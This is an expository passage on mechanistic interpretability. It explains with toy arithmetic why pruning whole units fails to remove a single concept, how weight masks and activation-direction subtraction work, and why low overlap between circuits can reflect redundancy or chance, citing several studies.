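*On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) studies how to transfer particular skills from a large general model into a small specialised one. It finds that skills are often not perfectly localised to a set of prunable parts, so researchers often can't cleanly isolate a skill by keeping some units and pruning the rest.

A small example shows why this makes removal difficult. Let *a* be 1 if a picture contains a crocodile, and let *b* be 1 if it contains water. Two units combine these signals and pass on the results unchanged:

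P = a + b

Q = a − b

The next layer computes the crocodile score as P + Q, which is 2a, and the water score as P − Q, which is 2b. Each score depends on only one concept, but computing either one takes both units. If a researcher removes Q, both scores become a + b, so the network can no longer tell crocodiles from water. If the researcher removes P instead, the crocodile score becomes a − b and the water score becomes b − a, so a picture with both gets the same scores as a picture with neither. Removing whole units therefore can't delete one concept and leave the other intact.

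A mask on weights can separate the two concepts, because their paths run through the same units but share no weights. Removing the two weights that carry *a* into P and Q leaves P = b and Q = −b, so the crocodile score is always 0 and the water score is still 2b.

This may be why Bayazit and colleagues could selectively suppress a set of facts by deleting weights but not by deleting neurons. It also helps explain why Li and Subramani found so little separation between tasks when they removed whole attention heads and MLP blocks, which are much larger than the units in this example.

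Even a weight mask fails if the signals are already mixed when they reach the weights that the search can remove. *On the creation of narrow AI* addresses this with further training, using a penalty that aligns the wanted skills with prunable parts while the model unlearns the others. This may produce a good specialised model, but it changes the weights, so the result no longer shows how the original network was organised.

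The same paper also found, in experiments on an artificial task, that networks sometimes need training on broad data to learn a narrow skill. This happens when skills build on one another. Such skills might not separate cleanly even with a perfect mask. If recognising a crocodile depends on recognising scales, for example, deleting "scales" should also damage "crocodile".

### Removing a direction instead of a part

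Another option is to keep the shared units and subtract only one concept's contribution to their activations. In the example, a crocodile adds (1, 1) to the activations of P and Q, while water adds (1, −1). A picture with both gives (2, 0). Subtracting the crocodile's contribution leaves (1, −1), which is what water alone would produce.

*Seeing Through Circuits* does this along the edges of a path. For each part, the method estimates a direction *v* from the average difference between activations on two kinds of input. It then changes the activation *h* to

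h_new = h − α · max(0, c) · v, where c ≈ (h · v) / (v · v)

Here *c* measures how strongly the activation points in the direction *v*, and α sets the strength of the change. With h = (2, 0), v = (1, 1) and α = 1, *c* is 1 and the result is (1, −1), as above.

Żukowska and colleagues report that this method defends CLIP, a model that matches images with text, against typographic attacks, in which text written on an image misleads the model about what the image shows. They also report that it corrects confusions between similar classes. A path can therefore help control a model even if its edges also carry other information.

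The method removes one concept without changing the other only if their directions are perpendicular, as they are in the example. If water added (1, 0) instead, part of its activation would lie in the crocodile direction, and removing that part would leave (0.5, −0.5). Two concepts can therefore interfere even if their directions are different.

### Low overlap can come from redundancy

Two masks can also be disjoint when the network could use the same weights for both concepts, because each search returns only one of several possible paths. Chen and colleagues found two paths for a single name task that overlapped by only 4.1%, so a low overlap between different tasks isn't enough to show that the network separates them.

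Csordás and colleagues found signs of such redundancy in their double-addition networks. They removed the first pair's weights from the hidden layers but left the input and output layers whole. The network still scored around 90% on the first pair. When they also limited the input and output layers to the weights needed for the full task, the score fell to between 7% and 25%, depending on the network. The hidden layers apparently contained other ways to add the first pair, which worked only with extra input or output weights.

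Redundancy also complicates the removal test. If multiplication still works after addition's path is removed, it may never have used that path, or a backup path may have taken over. A researcher could distinguish these cases by measuring how much the removed parts contribute to multiplication in the full network. Unchanged accuracy shows only that the network can multiply without those parts, which may be enough for someone who just wants to delete addition.

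Lepori and colleagues compared the paths for "inside" and "number" in one ResNet-50, using only the weights that all three searches for a concept had kept. In the convolutional layers, the overlap between the two concepts was 0.03 to 0.12. As a baseline, repeated searches for the same concept overlapped by at least 0.96 for "inside" but by as little as 0.13 for "number". In every layer, the overlap between concepts was lower than the overlap within either concept, which suggests that their paths are partly separate.

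But chance would also produce low overlap between the skills. Random masks as large as the individual paths would overlap by about 0.1, and the sets of weights common to all three searches would overlap even less by chance because they are smaller. The convolutional layers therefore provide no clear evidence that the network separates the two skills more than a random choice of weights would. In the final two layers, the overlap rose to 0.24 and 0.32, probably because both skills have to contribute to the same answer there.
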